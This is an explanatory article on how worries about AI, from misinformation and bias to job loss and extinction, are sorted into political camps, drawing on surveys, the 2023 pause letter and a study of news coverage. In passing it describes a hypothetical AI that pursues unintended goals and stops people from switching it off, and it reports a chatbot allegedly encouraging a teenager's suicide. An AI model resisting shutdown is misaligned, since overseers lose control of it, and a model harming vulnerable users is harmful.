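# AI risk and the political left and right: misinformation fears and catastrophe fears in public debate

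## What are the worries, and what makes a worry "left" or "right"?

Artificial intelligence (AI) loosely refers to computer systems that do work people once thought needed human reasoning, such as recognising a face or writing an essay. People have argued about its dangers for decades, but the subject reached a mass audience after November 2022, when the American company OpenAI released ChatGPT, a chatbot that answers questions in fluent prose. The worries people voice now range from faked campaign messages to human extinction. Commentators often assign worries about false information and bias to the left, and worries about extinction to technologists, the right, or nobody in particular. Testing that division requires first defining the worries, and then defining what "left-wing" means when it describes a worry instead of a person.

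### The worries

Misinformation is false or misleading content, whether or not anyone intends to deceive. In the summer of 2024 Grok, the chatbot on Elon Musk's social network X, wrongly told users that it was too late to put a new presidential candidate on the ballot in nine American states. Nobody has shown that anyone meant this to mislead. Disinformation is a narrower term for false content that someone spreads on purpose. In January 2024 a political consultant arranged phone calls to thousands of New Hampshire voters in which an imitation of President Biden's voice urged them to skip the state's primary. The call was also a deepfake, which is an image, recording or video made or altered by AI that shows a real person doing or saying something they did not.

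The distinction between misinformation and disinformation affects how researchers count stories. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) sorted thousands of news articles by the risk they described, using a standard list that puts disinformation under malicious use, next to cyberattacks, and misinformation under a separate heading. A count of "misinformation" stories based on that list can miss the Biden call.

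Algorithmic bias is systematic unfairness in a system's outputs. The left usually uses the phrase to mean bias by race, sex or income, while the right usually means bias against conservatives. Allaham and colleagues collected cases from left-leaning American outlets, including the arrest of Porcha Woodruff, who was eight months pregnant, after a facial recognition tool flagged her as a carjacking suspect. They also collected complaints from right-leaning outlets that Google's Gemini had drawn the founding fathers as people of colour.

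Another worry is job loss. In 2024 the Swedish payments company Klarna announced that its AI assistant was doing the work of 700 customer service agents, though the company went back to hiring people the next year. People also worry about harm to children, including sexual deepfakes of classmates and chatbots that deepen a teenager's despair. In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a sixteen-year-old Californian, sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged his suicide. Writers on AI call all these worries "present harms" because some harm of each kind is already occurring.

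Catastrophic risk is the risk that AI causes mass death or comparable damage, either because someone misuses it or because people lose control of it. For example, a terrorist could misuse a chatbot by having it guide them through making a biological weapon. Existential risk is the subset of catastrophic risk in which AI would end humanity or permanently ruin its future. The usual example is a system much more capable than its makers that pursues a goal they did not intend and prevents anyone from switching it off. An engineered plague that killed a tenth of the world's people would be catastrophic but not existential. AI has not caused harm on either scale, so those who fear these outcomes argue from forecasts, laboratory tests and smaller incidents.

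### Four things "a left-wing worry" can mean

In politics generally, the left puts more weight on equality and is more willing to use the state to achieve it, while the right puts more trust in markets and, in many countries, in tradition. In the United States, the Democrats are the main party of the left and the Republicans are the main party of the right.

A commentator who calls a worry left-wing may mean that left-wing people hold it more than right-wing people do, that left-wing politicians voice it, or that left-leaning media report it more. Or they may mean that the left favours the usual remedy, such as regulation, redistribution or rules on content. Each of these four claims needs its own evidence, and the worry about job loss is left-wing in some of these senses but not in others.

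For *BSA 42*, part of the British Social Attitudes series, Sippy, Margetts and colleagues (2025) asked people about eight uses of AI and let them pick their concerns from a list. The list included job losses for seven of the uses, and for all seven the most left-wing third of respondents picked that concern more often than the most right-wing third. The gap was widest for robotic care assistants, at 62 percent against 44. So in Britain job loss is a left-wing worry in the sense that people on the left are more likely to hold it, though many on the right share it.

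The labels "left" and "right" fit badly when American politicians worry about AI and jobs. Bernie Sanders, the socialist senator from Vermont, and Josh Hawley, a conservative Republican senator from Missouri, both warn of mass unemployment from AI. In November 2025, Hawley and Mark Warner, a Democrat from Virginia, introduced a bill that would make companies report the layoffs AI causes.

News coverage does not match opinion either. In the American articles that Allaham and colleagues studied, the category that includes job loss appeared most often in outlets slightly right of centre and least often in outlets further right, with the left in between. That category also covers inequality, cultural effects and environmental damage, so it only roughly measures coverage of jobs.

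In both Britain and the United States, people's worries about AI are a poor guide to whether they want it regulated. Sippy and colleagues found that large majorities at both ends of British politics, 76 percent on the left and 70 percent on the right, said laws and regulations would make them more comfortable with AI. The British right wants laws nearly as much as the left does, even though it is less worried about jobs. The question concerned rules for AI in general, however, and left and right might well have differed more if it had asked about taxing AI companies to support displaced workers. Earlier American studies that Sippy and colleagues review suggest that conservatives there tend to see AI as risky yet oppose regulatory oversight.

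### How a worry is told, and how much it counts

Whether a worry seems "left" or "right" depends partly on how people describe it. Framing means presenting an issue so that some aspects stand out and others recede. In *Framing*, the political scientist Entman (1993) wrote that a frame can define a problem, name its cause, pass moral judgment and recommend a remedy. His example was the cold war frame in American news, which presented foreign civil wars as the problem, communist rebels as the cause, atheist aggression as the moral charge against them, and American support for the other side as the remedy.

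The two bias stories differ on the same four functions. A reporter can present Woodruff's arrest as discrimination caused by skewed data and careless policing, and propose limits on police use of the tool. Another reporter can present the Gemini pictures as political manipulation caused by the company's own ideology, and propose keeping such views out of the product. Both reporters would be writing about algorithmic bias, but a reader could accept either account and reject the other.

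Wording alone can change what people choose. Entman cites an experiment by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, who asked people to choose between two programmes against a disease expected to kill 600. When one programme would save 200 people for certain and the other offered a one-third chance of saving everyone, 72 percent chose the certain option. When other subjects read that 400 people would die under the first programme, which is the same outcome, only 22 percent chose it. However, the subjects had no stake in the disease and no prior opinion about it, while people do bring opinions to politics. Entman warned that finding a frame in a text does not guarantee that it influences the audience, because readers interpret what they read through beliefs they already have.

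Agenda setting is a different kind of influence, over which issues seem important at all. The political scientist Bernard Cohen wrote in 1963 that the press may often fail to tell people what to think but is "stunningly successful in telling its readers what to think about". The classic test is McCombs and Shaw's 1972 paper *The Agenda-Setting Function of Mass Media*. During the 1968 presidential campaign, they asked 100 undecided voters in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, to name the main issues, regardless of what the candidates were saying. They also measured how much attention nine newspapers, magazines and broadcasters serving the town gave each issue. The voters' and the media's rankings of the issues had a correlation of 0.967 for prominent stories, where 1 is a perfect match.

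McCombs and Shaw also checked whether voters who leaned toward a candidate took their priorities from news about that candidate's party. In 18 of 24 comparisons, the voters' priorities were closer to the news as a whole. If people now choose outlets by politics, and those outlets stress different AI risks, the media could be setting two agendas where Chapel Hill had something close to one. But the study covered a single town and compared voters as a group with the media as a group, and McCombs and Shaw said their correlations did not prove that the media were the cause. The influence may also run the other way, because editors print what readers already care about.

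Salience is how high an issue ranks among the things people care about or vote on. (Entman uses the same word for prominence inside a text.) Pollsters often measure it by asking for the most important problem facing the country, and Wlezien (2003), in *On the Salience of Political Issues*, argued that this question mixes up two things. An issue is important to a voter if it weighs heavily in the voter's judgment of politicians. It is a problem if the voter is not getting what he or she wants. In his model, how far an issue counts as an important problem is the product of the two:

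importance × distance between what the voter wants and what the voter gets

A voter's most important problem is the issue with the largest product of importance and distance, where distance is the gap between the policy she wants and the one she has. Suppose she gives AI an importance of 0.1 and a distance of 8, for a product of 0.8, and gives prices an importance of 0.4 and a distance of 3, for a product of 1.2. She names prices. If inflation then falls and the distance on prices shrinks to 1, the product for prices drops to 0.4 and she names AI, although her view of AI has not changed. A recession or a war has the opposite effect. A person can sincerely fear extinction and never vote on it, so a small share of voters naming AI as the top problem is weak evidence that few people worry about it.

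### When a worry becomes a political issue

People can disagree about an issue for years before it becomes political. Ministers and officials argued over European integration for decades while most voters paid little attention. Allaham and colleagues draw on earlier political science to list three conditions an issue must meet to count as politicized. The first is polarization, which here means that opposed political positions exist, or that rival camps give parts of the issue very different prominence. The second is intense media coverage. The third is resonance, which means that the public regards the issue as relevant.

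AI clearly meets the condition on coverage, since several studies have recorded a sharp rise in news about it. Allaham and colleagues take the differences they found between left-wing and right-wing outlets as signs of polarization, and conclude that AI risks are starting to become politicized. But their data are articles, so they can't show whether the issue resonates with readers, which only surveys and elections can test.

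All three conditions matter, because a worry that meets only two of them can stay out of party conflict. Harm to children has high salience, since it has had heavy coverage and strikes parents as urgent, but low polarization. In August 2025, Republican and Democratic attorneys general from 44 American states and territories signed a joint letter warning AI companies about such harm. A dispute between two schools of AI researchers can be as bitter as a party fight but lack resonance if hardly anyone outside the field has heard of it.

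### Beyond left and right

Even a perfect measure of left and right would miss some of the politics of AI. Evans, Heath and Lalljee (1996), in *Measuring Left-Right and Libertarian-Authoritarian Values in the British Electorate*, argued that voters' core values lie along two lines. The left-right line concerns equality, and they measured it with statements such as whether government should redistribute income to the less well off. The libertarian-authoritarian line concerns personal freedom, with statements on the death penalty, censorship, obedience in schools and the right to protest. When they analysed the answers of a few hundred British voters, the statements fell into two distinct groups, as they had expected. "Libertarian" here means someone who values personal liberty, who may also be a socialist. Americans more often use the word for believers in small government and free markets.

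Evans and his co-authors had good reason to ask about concrete statements. They also asked people to place themselves on a left-right scale, and in the second round of interviews only eight of 216 could not do so. But 39 said they did not know what "left" meant, and 45 of the others' answers defined it as being extreme or militant, without saying what the extremists wanted. A poll that sorts people by the label they give themselves may sort them by something other than their views on equality.

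On AI, the libertarian-authoritarian scale sometimes shows a division that the left-right scale hides. Sippy and colleagues used both scales and found that left and right were equally negative about driverless cars, while authoritarians were clearly more negative than libertarians. Authoritarians were much keener than libertarians on facial recognition in policing. The liberty scale can't replace the left-right scale on jobs, either. Authoritarians were more likely than libertarians to worry about police jobs lost to facial recognition, but less likely to worry about jobs lost to chatbots.

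Another divide is between populists and the establishment. Populists, who can be on the left or the right, believe that a powerful elite has captured institutions that ought to serve ordinary people. In *British Social Attitudes 34*, Harding noted that many observers had detected a growing "anti-politics" mood in Britain that spanned left and right. That mood was about politicians and doesn't necessarily imply resentment of technology companies, but there is a similar overlap in the American debate. Sanders and Hawley agree on little else, but both attack the power of the AI companies. Hawley's opponents within his own political camp are the investors and founders of the tech right, who want fast development and light regulation. A left-right scale represents this disagreement poorly. On the scale that Evans and his co-authors used, agreeing that big business benefits owners at the expense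 of workers counts as a left-wing answer. A conservative who distrusts AI companies would score further left on that item than a conservative who invests in them, though both may vote Republican.

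## Who sorts AI worries into political camps, and how?

The first people to sort AI worries into camps were thinking of researchers, not voters. They put researchers and advocates who prioritize catastrophic risk from advanced systems in the AI safety camp, and those who prioritize present harms and corporate power in the AI ethics camp. Party labels came later, and commentators still disagree about where the safety camp belongs on the left-right spectrum.

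The AI safety and AI ethics camps formed separately. Justen's *A guide to the AI tribes* traces the safety camp back to around 1995 and the Extropians, a mailing list of people who hoped technology would free them from biological and political limits. A teenage member, Eliezer Yudkowsky, wanted superhuman AI as soon as possible. He later came to fear it because he could not find a design he trusted to be benevolent, and his blog grew into a community that took the problem seriously before the mainstream did. The ethics camp formed in the mid-2010s, when researchers in universities and AI companies were finding racial bias in facial recognition and in software for prison sentencing. Timnit Gebru, one of its leading figures, studied bias at Google until 2020, when she lost her job in a dispute over a paper about the dangers of large language models, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT.

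### The quarrel of 2023

The camps came into open conflict over the Future of Life Institute's 2023 letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments*. The institute, a nonprofit that works on extreme risks from technology, asked every AI lab to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. More than 30,000 people signed, including Elon Musk and Yoshua Bengio, who had won the Turing Award, the highest prize in computing.

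The letter's first question was whether to let machines "flood our information channels with propaganda and untruth", and its second was whether to automate away all the jobs. The questions about nonhuman minds that might replace people and about losing control of civilisation came later, though people tend to remember the letter as a warning about runaway machines. The institute's proposed remedies included watermarks to help people tell real media from synthetic media, and legal liability for harm.

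The letter cited "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots", the paper over which Gebru lost her job. The parrots are language models, which on this view string words together without understanding them. Gebru, Bender and colleagues (2023) rejected the campaign in *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*. They agreed with the letter about watermarks, which they had proposed themselves, but called its talk of powerful digital minds "fearmongering and AI hype". They traced this talk to "a dangerous ideology called longtermism", the view that the effects of our actions on the far future are among the most important considerations in ethics. They wrote that the letter addressed none of the harms already under way, such as the exploitation of workers, the theft of data, the explosion of synthetic media and the concentration of power among a few people.

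That was unfair regarding synthetic media, as their own agreement about watermarks suggests. But the two groups disagreed about whom to hold responsible. The letter's signatories described an "out-of-control race" to build minds that nobody can reliably control. Gebru and her co-authors answered that companies build these systems for profit, that regulators can stop them, and that talk of powerful minds lets the builders avoid responsibility.

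Critics made the charge of elitism from the start. Gebru and colleagues refused to adjust to "the priorities of a few privileged individuals". In *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*, one of them, Margaret Mitchell, told Reuters that ignoring active harms was "a privilege that some of us don't have". The group also noticed that a footnote to the letter listed eugenics among the technologies with "potentially catastrophic" effects that society had managed to pause, and pointed out that eugenics had done actual harm.

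The Future of Life Institute replied the same day in *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter* (2023). Its staff answered "Absolutely not" to the question of whether they were unconcerned about present harms, and named discrimination, misinformation, damage to workers and concentrated economic power as problems that deserve attention. They wrote that present and future harms are "not mutually exclusive challenges". Researchers have since tested whether attention to one reduces attention to the other in practice.

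Two months later the safety camp issued a single sentence, which the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) made public on 30 May: "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The sentence did not mention propaganda or jobs, and it proposed no remedy. That probably helped to attract people who would never have signed the first letter. The leaders of OpenAI, Google and Microsoft had not signed the pause letter, as Semafor noted in *The AI factions of Silicon Valley* (2023). The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed the new statement, as did Bengio and his fellow Turing Award winner Geoffrey Hinton. In the press release, Dan Hendrycks, the center's director, did mention misinformation as one of the "immediate AI risks" that governments were already grappling with.

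The safety camp's leaders named misinformation as a danger each time, except in the extinction sentence itself. If misinformation is a left-wing worry, the people who wrote the best-known warnings about catastrophe shared it.

### What the camps said about each other

*Don't slip into binary thinking about AI* (Thorburn et al., 2023) collects complaints from both the AI ethics and AI safety camps. People in the ethics camp said the safety camp had dismissed their concerns as dumb, had more money and better access to governments, and never explained how AI was supposed to kill everyone. They also argued that elites worry about extinction because it is the one AI harm that would reach them. An algorithm that wrongly refuses loans or flags suspects mostly hurts people with less power.

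People in the safety camp complained that critics answered them with ridicule instead of argument. Critics had called their concern a fetish and a religion, and had dismissed language models as "spicy autocorrect". Some in the camp felt that fixing biased algorithms while ignoring uncontrollable AI was like rearranging the deck chairs on the Titanic. Thorburn and his co-authors stress that they are describing stereotypes. They withheld some of their references to protect individuals, so readers can't trace every insult to its source.

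Thorburn and his co-authors also think the main real disagreement is over how likely it is that someone will build an AI that nobody can control. The safety camp thinks this will eventually be possible if the technology keeps developing, while the ethics camp, as they describe it, thinks the chance is negligible for the foreseeable future. Much of the rest of the dispute follows from this difference. People who expect uncontrollable AI see research on preventing it as ordinary prudence, while those who don't expect it think the research takes money and talent from people whom AI is hurting now. They note that the left and the right each include people who take the risk seriously and people who dismiss it.

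The ethics camp was still making its complaint in September 2026. After another round of warnings from the heads of AI companies, Domino and Weedon (2026) wrote in *Who Is AI Risk For?* that imagined future catastrophes had dominated the discussion, and asked what AI was doing to people and their rights "right now".

### The TESCREAL charge

Some critics went further and attacked the safety camp's intellectual origins. In 2023 Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres, a former longtermist, coined the acronym TESCREAL for transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. The first four are overlapping hopes that technology will transform or surpass human beings and carry their successors into space. Rationalism here means the community around Yudkowsky, and effective altruism is a movement that uses evidence and argument to find how to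 do the most good.

According to a summary by DAIR, Gebru's research institute, *The TESCREAL Bundle* argues that the drive to build artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with abilities as broad as a person's, grew out of twentieth-century Anglo-American eugenics. The paper also argues that the eugenicists' racism, classism and ableism remain widespread among the people building such AI, and that these people use the language of "safety" to evade accountability.

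Torres (2026), in *AI Safety, Explained*, argues that the traditional aims of AI safety are "broadly pro-extinctionist" because posthumans would replace human beings. The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the term "existential risk" in 2002, and Torres reads it as covering any event that would prevent a cosmic utopia of digital posthumans. Torres says that Bostrom, Yudkowsky and others thought superintelligent AI was both the best route to that utopia and the gravest threat to it, so they set out to "align" the AI, which by their definition meant making it deliver the utopia.

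The conclusion depends heavily on the definition. Someone can want to stop AI from killing people without wanting digital posthumans, and Torres limits the claim to the field "as traditionally conceived". The 2023 extinction statement was also signed by people who study pandemics, climate change and nuclear technology, and a signature on it doesn't show whether the signatory wants posthumans.

The critics are partly right about the history, though, and writers friendlier to the safety camp concede this. Justen, whose employer receives money from the camp's largest funder, also starts his account with the Extropians. He adds that in 2010 Yudkowsky introduced the founders of DeepMind, now Google's AI laboratory, to Peter Thiel, who gave them their first major investment. Thiel later became one of Donald Trump's best-known backers in Silicon Valley. But someone could also use the camp's history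 to label it left-wing, because most of its philanthropic money has come from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook and a large donor to Democrats. A link to eugenics doesn't reliably indicate left or right either, since early supporters of eugenics included socialists such as Sidney Webb.

Brennan's *The "TESCREAL" Bungle* gives the fullest reply. Brennan agrees that the concept helps show outsiders what many people in Silicon Valley assume. Yudkowsky wants to halt AI research and the investor Marc Andreessen wants to speed it up, yet both assume that human minds aren't unique and that AI will largely determine the future. Brennan suggests that a medieval peasant would likewise see Republicans and Democrats as alike, because both believe in elections. But it is a mistake to treat shared assumptions as a single creed, since an effective altruist can fear advanced AI and reject transhumanism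 altogether.

Brennan also argues that Torres and the longtermists disagree mostly about facts. Anyone who expects AI to threaten extinction within thirty years will worry about it, whether or not they are a longtermist. The origins of a belief may explain who holds it, but they can't show whether AI is dangerous. Torres favours a moratorium on AI research, perhaps a permanent one, which is a stronger demand than the six-month pause that Gebru and her co-authors attacked.

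### From two camps to three

Some observers already saw more than two camps in 2023. Fortune's *The A.I. safety debate isn't just polarized* (2023) counted "at least three extremes": people trying to ward off doomsday, the firm critic Meredith Whittaker, and Andreessen, who wanted everyone to build AI as fast as possible. Andreessen thought fears about bias and hate speech in AI continued the fights over what people may post on social media, and he rejected both as attempts to impose a "niche morality". Much of the American right later came to talk about misinformation in a similar way.

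A better-known scheme appeared that September, when the security expert Bruce Schneier and the data scientist Nathan Sanders published *The A.I. Wars Have Three Factions, and They All Crave Power* (2023). They sorted people by vocabulary, which they thought revealed a faction's motives. "Doomsayers" talk about safety and fear that AI will wipe out humanity. "Reformers" talk about ethics or integrity and point to racist policing, sexist hiring software, surveillance and misinformation that undermines elections. "Warriors" talk about national security. Some of them fear terrorists with weapons of mass destruction and others fear defeat by China, but Schneier and Sanders suspected that many just wanted money.

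Schneier and Sanders sided with the reformers and called the doomsayers' case hype. They also linked the doomsayers to right-wing views, citing reports that Musk wanted the most cultured and intelligent people to have more children and wanted to restrict the vote to parents. But they never assigned a faction to a party, and they thought left and right could agree on making AI companies more transparent.

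The scheme doesn't classify individuals well. It places Sam Altman of OpenAI among the warriors because he asked for regulation against criminals and terrorists, although he had signed the extinction statement four months earlier. It also splits catastrophic risk between two factions, assigning machines that escape control to the doomsayers and terrorists with engineered viruses to the warriors, even though many of the same researchers work on both. The essay mentions mass unemployment early on as a dystopia worth avoiding, but none of the three factions takes it up.

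### How the camps acquired party labels

Mehlman and Perault (2024) sorted people by the remedy they favoured rather than by party. They described a new contest between "AI regulation optimists" and "AI regulation skeptics", following a period when most Democrats and most Republicans saw technology as a force for good.

Two weeks later, Axios' *AI safety becomes a partisan battlefield* (2024) came closer to the familiar view that misinformation and bias are concerns of the left, while extinction is not a partisan concern. Axios reasoned that "no one wants" AI plotting to wipe out humankind. It linked the divide over misinformation and bias to the guardrails, or limits on chatbot output, that companies had added to reduce lies and hate speech. When the guardrails went too far, as with the pictures of the founding fathers, people on the right took this as proof that the products were "woke".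 Musk and his allies then set out to redefine safety as the removal of such limits.

The reasoning about remedies is sound, but the reasoning about extinction is weak because people can all dislike an outcome and still disagree about how likely it is and what to do about it. Nobody wants extinction, but nobody wants mislabeled poisonous mushrooms either, and those are Axios's own example of misinformation. Axios itself quoted Yann LeCun, then a senior AI scientist at Meta, who said researchers should first have some hint of a design for a system smarter than a house cat.

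Justen drew the same line more firmly and for a different reason. He argued that the ethics camp had merged into "a broader left-leaning coalition largely opposed to AI", which he named "Bluesky AI" after the social network where its members gather. He did not assign the safety camp to a party, and he described its typical member as fond of technology. On the right, he distinguished the tech right from the base of Trump's MAGA ("Make America Great Again") movement, which distrusts the big technology companies. He defines a tribe partly by its friendships, funders and annual events. Readers may want to consider his employer's funding when he calls the safety camp's rivals left-wing, though he is frank about the safety camp's own feuds. His list of Bluesky AI's current worries includes bias, the exploitation of data workers, water, energy, copyright and damage to critical thinking, but not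 misinformation.

Sorting people by what they write about AI may not produce a left and a right at all. *AI discourse analyzed*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, used an AI model to summarise the views of some 740 prominent accounts from about 400,000 tweets, then grouped the summaries. The five resulting groups include a "Pragmatic Safety Establishment", people who think doom is likely, and sceptics of the whole approach to building AI. None of the five is a left-wing or right-wing group. But the summaries covered only views on AI, so the method could easily have missed an existing political division.

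*As the US Midterms Approach, AI Is Going to Emerge* (Schneier on Security, 2026) proposes a division between populists and institutionalists, with Trump's Republicans as the populists and the Democrats as defenders of established institutions. The essay immediately concedes that Trump's executive order on AI "shattered" this frame, because the order served economic elites at the expense of consumer protections that populists like.

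Some on the right attribute both fears to a single hostile camp. *The Emerging AI Safety Blob* (2026), published by the Foundation for Freedom Online, a group that campaigns against what it calls the censorship industry, describes some AI safety experts as "regulatory migrants" from counter-disinformation and calls them a partisan class posing as neutral. It cites a safety researcher who once wanted special restrictions on Trump's speech, and the chief executive of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, who has argued for open borders. A few people's past opinions are weak evidence about a whole field, but the accusation matters because someone who accepts it will hear a warning about extinction as left-wing.

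### The six factions of 2026

The most detailed of these schemes is *The AI factions* (Gage, 2026), which names six factions. Kate Gage revises the guide as the factions change, and the latest edition appeared three days after the November midterm elections. She runs the Higher Ground Institute, a progressive nonprofit whose sister organization, Higher Ground Labs, invests in campaign technology for Democrats and progressive causes.

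The tech right believes that AI will bring abundance, that regulation protects the biggest companies and helps China, and that Congress should pass a single federal law that overrides state laws. Its money comes from investors such as Andreessen and from OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. The MAGA populists vote for the same party but disagree with much of this. Gage describes them as the Republican voters who turned against data centres. The American Conservative's *How AI Is Splitting the Right* lists the populist right's worries more fully: displaced workers, an economy remade around Big Tech, vast power in the hands of an unaccountable few, and harm to families and children. It is less clear who speaks for these voters. A group named Humans First says it represents them, but people familiar with the administration told Axios, for *AI scrambles the political map* (2026), that the group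 had no influence in the White House.

The AI safety faction believes that advanced AI could be catastrophic, that the leading companies need binding rules now, and that both parties must take up the cause. Its political network has backed candidates from both parties. Gage considers the AI ethics faction influential, but it spends nothing on elections. The pragmatists "shape bill text, not campaigns".

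The AI populists are the newest faction. Tech workers, teachers' unions and Democratic donors fund them. Gage explained in her September edition that the other five factions are defined by their answer to "what is AI?" and the AI populists by their answer to "who has power?" The AI populists think most people are open to AI as a technology but object to oligarchy, corruption and damage to the climate. They see deepfakes, surveillance and job loss as both legitimate concerns and "organizing gateways", meaning that someone who joins over a deepfake may stay to demand a different distribution of wealth. Gage calls the faction "the accountability wing of the progressive movement", but after the midterms, in which every candidate it targeted lost, she warned readers that a good year for Democrats might explain the result.

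Gage also explains how the factions use the same words differently. "Safety" means preventing extinction to the AI safety faction, preventing bias and discrimination to the ethics faction, and protecting children to the MAGA populists. The tech right sees it as a pretext for regulatory capture, in which big companies obtain rules that keep out smaller rivals. Andreessen's firm uses "democratize AI" to mean releasing models openly with little regulation, while the AI populists use it to mean public ownership and access. "Accountability" means tests of AI models to the safety faction, and antitrust cases and subpoenas to the AI populists.

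This complicates attempts to measure the politics of AI. If a Republican and a Democrat both tell a pollster that they want "AI safety," the Republican may be thinking of a child's chatbot and the Democrat of a biased hiring tool. The names of the camps cause similar problems. Thorburn and his co-authors object that reserving "safety" for extinction risk implies that discrimination is not a safety issue for the people it hurts, and that "ethics" is an odd name for one side when several of the most prominent moral philosophers working on AI are longtermists.

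### Three worries on four maps

A simple test of these schemes is to ask where each would put deepfakes, job loss and extinction.

| Scheme | Deepfakes | Job loss | Extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| The two camps of 2023 | Both camps | AI safety, in the pause letter | AI safety |
| Schneier and Sanders | Reformers | No faction | Doomsayers |
| Justen | No tribe in particular | AI safety and the MAGA base | AI safety |
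| Gage | AI populists | AI populists | AI safety |

Commentators consistently attribute fears of extinction to the same people, under different names, but disagree about those people's politics. Justen assigns them to no party, while the Foundation for Freedom Online treats them as partisan opponents of Trump. Gage reports that the safety faction courts both parties, but she counts its quarrel with the ethics camp among fights "within the left". The critics who coined TESCREAL link the same people to eugenics and group them with Andreessen, whose political network spent millions in 2026 on the opposing side.

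Deepfakes are the best case for a left-right scheme, since the reformers and the AI populists both lean left, but even here it depends on what the deepfake shows. A faked speech by a candidate fits the reformers' worry about elections. A sexual deepfake of a schoolgirl raises concerns about child protection, which is what MAGA populists mean by "safety".

Job loss is the hardest worry to sort into two camps. It doesn't clearly belong to either ethics or safety, because some layoffs have already happened but the mass unemployment people fear has not. In 2023 the pause letter's signatories asked about automating all the jobs, while Gebru and her co-authors wrote about exploited workers and underpaid gig workers. Sorting by left and right would put the AI populists and the MAGA populists at opposite ends, even though their complaints are nearly the same. Trade unions don't all take one side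 either. Gage points out that teachers' unions help fund the AI populists, while building workers want the construction jobs that data centres bring.

Sorting people into two sides also leaves out those who reject both fears. Andreessen dismisses warnings about both bias and doom, so he has no place on a line from ethics to safety. On a line from left to right, he falls beside his opponent Josh Hawley. Other issues group people differently. According to Axios, Greg Casar, who chairs the progressives in the House of Representatives, hopes to work with libertarian Republicans against AI surveillance. When some child-safety groups asked for age checks on AI products, the Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil liberties group, signed a letter against such checks with Americans for Prosperity, which campaigns for lower taxes and smaller government.

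## Do left-leaning and right-leaning news outlets report different AI risks?

In a count of nearly 8,000 American articles, right-leaning news outlets reported discrimination by AI more often than left-leaning ones, and the two sides reported misinformation about equally often. This is evidence against the idea that misinformation and bias are mainly worries of the left. But the two sides meant different things by discrimination, and most of the right-leaning articles came from a few opinionated websites.

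### How the researchers counted

Allaham and colleagues searched GDELT, a database of online news from around the world, for 40 terms such as "chatbot", "deepfake" and "predictive policing". The search returned about 921,000 links to English-language articles published in six countries between January 2022 and October 2024. After they removed news aggregators and press-release services, 178,172 links remained, but the researchers could download only 31,252 of the articles. The others had disappeared or were behind paywalls or sign-up pages.

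They then used OpenAI's language model GPT-4o to find the articles that described an effect of AI on people or society and to summarise each harmful effect in a sentence. The model also assigned each summary to one of seven categories from the MIT AI Risk Repository, which combines 56 earlier lists of AI risks. An article that describes several harms can count in several categories.

To check the model, the researchers sorted 300 of the summaries by hand. The model scored 0.90 out of 1 on F1, a measure that falls when a model misses cases or picks wrong ones. Errors at that rate are unlikely to explain ten-point gaps between left and right.

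The American part of the sample has 7,983 articles from 69 outlets. (The paper's text has 7,893, apparently a mistake, since its tables and overall total fit the higher number.) The researchers took each outlet's political leaning from Media Bias/Fact Check, a website that rates news sources from left to right. The rating applies to the whole outlet, so a conservative columnist's article in the Washington Post counts as left of centre.

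### The same categories, different complaints

These are the shares of articles that reported each kind of risk in the outlets furthest to the right and furthest to the left, according to Allaham and colleagues:

| Risk | Right-leaning outlets | Left-leaning outlets |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse by malicious actors | 43.1% | 36.2% |
| Discrimination and toxicity | 36.1% | 24.9% |
| Socioeconomic and environmental harm | 25.7% | 36.7% |
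| Misinformation | 20.8% | 21.6% |

Right-leaning outlets' lead on discrimination is less surprising given that many of their stories were about bias against conservatives. Some warned that ChatGPT favours the left because it learned from Wikipedia. Others complained that moderation systems flag a negative comment about women as hateful more readily than the same comment about men. Left-leaning outlets wrote about mortgage software that turned down applicants of colour, and about far-right websites in the training data that led chatbots to produce hate speech. The discrimination category counts both kinds of complaint together, so it can't show which side wrote more about racial bias, though it may well have been left-leaning outlets.

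Similarly, the MIT definition of malicious use includes automated censorship as well as propaganda, cyberattacks and scams. A story accusing the government of using AI to "clean the internet of conservative thought" therefore counts as malicious use, as does a story about a terrorist using a chatbot. Left-leaning outlets warned that AI could promote a far-right agenda on social media or help conspiracy theorists spread false claims of voter fraud. Very few of their articles mentioned terrorists getting advice on biological weapons. The 43.1 percent is thus poor evidence that the right worries more about catastrophic misuse, particularly as the researchers did not report how much of the category was censorship, fraud or weapons.

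The near tie on misinformation is also hard to interpret, because the MIT list counts deliberate disinformation as misuse. If left-leaning outlets ran many more stories about deepfaked candidates, the difference would not show up in the misinformation figures. The model may not have applied this distinction strictly, though, because the examples under misinformation include false information that misleads voters. The tie does show that right-leaning outlets still covered misinformation. Some of them warned, much as left-leaning outlets did, that AI-generated content could damage elections and democracy.

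### Where extinction appeared

Coverage of extinction challenges the usual division most directly. The MIT list puts extinction under the safety, failures and limitations of AI systems, together with products that work badly. Within this category, left-leaning outlets mostly wrote about the bad products, such as a ChatGPT with no "real moral compass" and guardrails that users could easily break, while right-leaning outlets concentrated on AI that might wipe out humankind or escape its control. Allaham and colleagues found no politicized language on either side in this coverage. They also found that, in stories about people's relations with AI, left-leaning outlets worried about doctors who accept a system's output without enough scrutiny, and right-leaning outlets about loneliness.

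These contrasts rest on examples that the researchers chose, but an earlier analysis by the same team measured how often each risk appeared. *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (2025) covered 16,312 articles from 27 countries and used a different list of risks, which gave existential risk its own category. Existential risk appeared in 9.1 percent of articles from right-leaning outlets and 6.8 percent of articles from left-leaning ones. Environmental harm appeared in 0.7 percent of the right-leaning articles and 2.4 percent of the left-leaning ones. The gap on existential risk is small, the articles are not all American, and GPT-4o sorted them less reliably, with an F1 score of 0.60 across all categories. Still, the result is consistent with the examples and is evidence against the idea that right-leaning media ignore the fear of extinction.

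Outlets on both sides gave that fear much less space than more familiar problems. About half of the articles in the 27 countries reported what the researchers called societal risks, chiefly economic harm and political deception. *Disappointment or hype*, a separate study of three leading American dailies, also found that they emphasised everyday uses and current effects of AI over speculative futures.

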